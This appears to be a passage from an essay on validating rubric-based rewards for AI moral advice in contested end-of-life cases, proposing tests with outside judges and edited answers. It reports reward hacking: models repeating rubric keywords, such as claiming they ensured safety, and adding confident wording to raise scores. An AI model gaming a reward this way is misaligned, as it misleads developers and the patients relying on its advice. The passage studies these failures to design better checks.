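**Weak, middling and strong reasoning.** MoReBench's weak essays left out important considerations, so they were easy to identify. A harder test would use answers of equal length that mention the same facts. In the directive case, the strong answer might rest on Adler's argument about another illness, the middling one on a general appeal to autonomy, and the weak one on the hospital's need for the bed.

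The developer should repeat this test whenever the wording of a criterion changes, because small changes in wording can change a score even if the reasoning is the same. Zhu and Lazar applied pairs of human-written and model-written criteria with similar meanings to the same answers. In 73% of the cases where the two gave different results, the answer failed the human-written criterion and passed the model-written one.

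**Equally good opposite conclusions.** Ethicists who reject an answer's conclusion should be the ones to confirm that its argument is strong. Someone who agrees with Boyd would assess Adler's answer, and vice versa. The developer would then compare the average scores of answers that favor stopping and answers that favor continuing across many cases.

The margin of 0.05 requires the developer to show that the difference is small. The *MOREBENCH* results would not pass, because their confidence interval was too wide. If the answers varied as much as those essays and the observed difference were 0.02, the developer would need about 150 cases to pass. The developer should also compare the conclusions within each type of case, so that opposite biases do not cancel out.

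**Irrelevant changes.** The developer can test the reward before training by editing answers. A paraphrase, extra headings or a more confident tone should hardly affect the score, but deleting the explanation of why the directive outweighs the remark should clearly lower it. After training, the developer can add irrelevant facts to the cases, such as a bad smell in the meeting room, and check whether the model's answers shift. Measuring a shift to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 answers to each version if the model is evenly split and the developer tests only one case.

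The model must also respond to relevant changes, because stability alone is easy to produce. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed their untrained model four examples of good answers, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 2.1%. The model also sided less often with the person telling the story. But the share of its answers that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 29.0%, which a developer who tested only the order of the options would have missed.

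**Outside judges** should include ethicists and relatives who had no part in writing the rubric. They would compare answers from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. If they preferred the trained model 60% of the time, about 100 independent comparisons would put the whole confidence interval above 50%.

Outside judge models can add more comparisons cheaply, but they should come from different developers than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller loss of quality than an unrelated judge did. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, the related judge passed answers that the unrelated judge failed, up from about a quarter before training.

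These comparisons should start early in training. When the researchers retrained their medical model with the weighted sum, its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so a developer who waited until the end would have missed the best time to stop.

The outside judges should also compare the reward with simpler training methods. In the same study, a model trained to imitate example answers scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, well above the untrained model and the one trained with the weighted sum. For contested moral cases, the examples would have to include good arguments for each side. If imitation produced better answers than the rubric reward, the developer would have little reason to use the reward.

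### How models differ from consultants

When an ethics consultant asks a patient's daughter why she objects, her reply can change the advice. A model can write "I would ask the family why they object" and may earn the points even though no one replies. Shan and Shao describe a similar problem in which models learn to repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by stating that they have ensured safety.

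A developer could make the criterion meaningful by having an actor or another model play the daughter, as a hospital might when testing candidates. The score would depend on what the model being tested asked and how it used her replies. This would cost more than scoring one written answer but would be much closer to the consultant's job.

Consultants also answer to an institution. Colleagues can question their notes, doctors can decline their recommendations, and a hospital can stop using them. Yoon and colleagues found that some assessments of ethics services also covered the services' financial and administrative support. Scoring a model's answers cannot show whether a hospital gives families a way to challenge the model's advice, so the hospital would have to assess that separately.

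Ethics consultants and AI models in training differ most in how often they are scored. A typical American ethics service handles only a few cases a year, and most consultants have reasons unrelated to ECQAT for helping a patient. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each training step used 64 prompts with eight answers each, so the model received scores for 153,600 answers over 300 steps. A trick that appeared by chance in one answer out of 1,000 would turn up about 150 times at that rate, and every undeserved reward would make it more common.

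Some lessons from hospitals still apply under this pressure, because judging moral advice involves the same difficulty whether a person or a model gives it. Agreement with the majority is a poor measure of reasoning on contested cases, and satisfaction is a poor substitute for quality. Coarse scores are more reliable than fine ones, and raters need practice on shared examples.

Lessons that rely on a consultant's good faith are less useful for evaluating models. An imperfect checklist can help a consultant who wants to give good advice remember steps that are easy to forget. The same checklist, used as a reward, can make a model worse if some items are easier to fake than to do. A certificate that lasts several years also makes little sense for a model that changes with further training, so each new version would need testing again.

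Models are easier to test repeatedly than consultants are. A consultant who saw two versions of the directive case would recognise the second, but a model can answer hundreds of versions without remembering the others. A developer can also retest every low-scoring model, whereas Magnus worried that people who had failed the portfolio pilot would not return for an oral exam, which would make it hard to check whether their low scores were right.

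### Eloquence and schools of ethics

A score meant to reward good reasoning can also teach a model the style that tends to accompany it, even when the judge rates the right qualities. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the judge's overall preference correlated closely with its ratings of how well an argument dealt with opposing views (0.94) and less closely with its ratings of logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53). But of the style features the researchers measured, words such as "must" and "should" had the strongest association with reward, and the trained model used more of them without making better judgments.

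The developer could test whether the reward favors style over reasoning by having a skilled writer polish the weak arguments and rewrite the strong ones in plain, hesitant language. If the polished weak arguments scored higher, the reward would mostly measure style, and the developer should not use it. Even a reward that passed could go wrong later, so the outside judges should also compare plain versions of the trained model's answers.

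Another objection is that the reward would favour one school of ethics. In the same experiment, the model's style changed in largely the same way whichever of five ethical theories it had to argue from. Its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000 when it argued as a Kantian. This is evidence against a drift towards Kantian language in that experiment, but all five theories come from Western philosophy, and most of MoReBench's experts came from three English-speaking countries.

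The invented rubric is not neutral either. Half of its points depend on working out what the patient wanted, an emphasis that reflects American professional standards. An ethicist who thinks families should make such decisions together might reject it. Under the rubric, an answer can argue that the family's interests matter in their own right, as long as it doesn't present them as the patient's wishes, but the argument would still earn less credit than some ethicists think it deserves.

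Testing the reward on answers that reach opposite conclusions would not reveal this bias if everyone who wrote the answers shared the same assumption. The developer should therefore recruit writers and judges from several moral traditions and state which norms it assumed when designing the reward. A hospital in a country with different norms might need a different rubric.

### Validation without right answers

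The most basic objection is that nobody can validate a score for contested cases if those cases have no right answers. This is true of a score for the verdict, because validating it would require settling the dispute, and none of the five tests could show whether Adler or Boyd is right.

But many questions about the quality of an argument have right answers, even in a contested case. A response can be wrong about whether the directive covers permanent unconsciousness, leave out important evidence by ignoring the remark, or recommend stopping treatment after arguing for continuing it. Developers can plant these mistakes and check whether the reward detects them. They can also check whether it favours good reasoning in settled cases, though a reward that works there could still fail when the considerations are more evenly balanced.

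A developer could also use cases that were contested until new evidence settled them. Suppose the patient's sister later finds a letter, written a week before the patient lost consciousness, that explains what the patient meant by "every chance". The developer would give the model the case without the letter, then check whether high-scoring answers included a recommendation to look for evidence of what the remark meant more often than low-scoring ones did. If they didn't, the reward would have missed an important part of good reasoning, whatever anyone thinks about stopping treatment.
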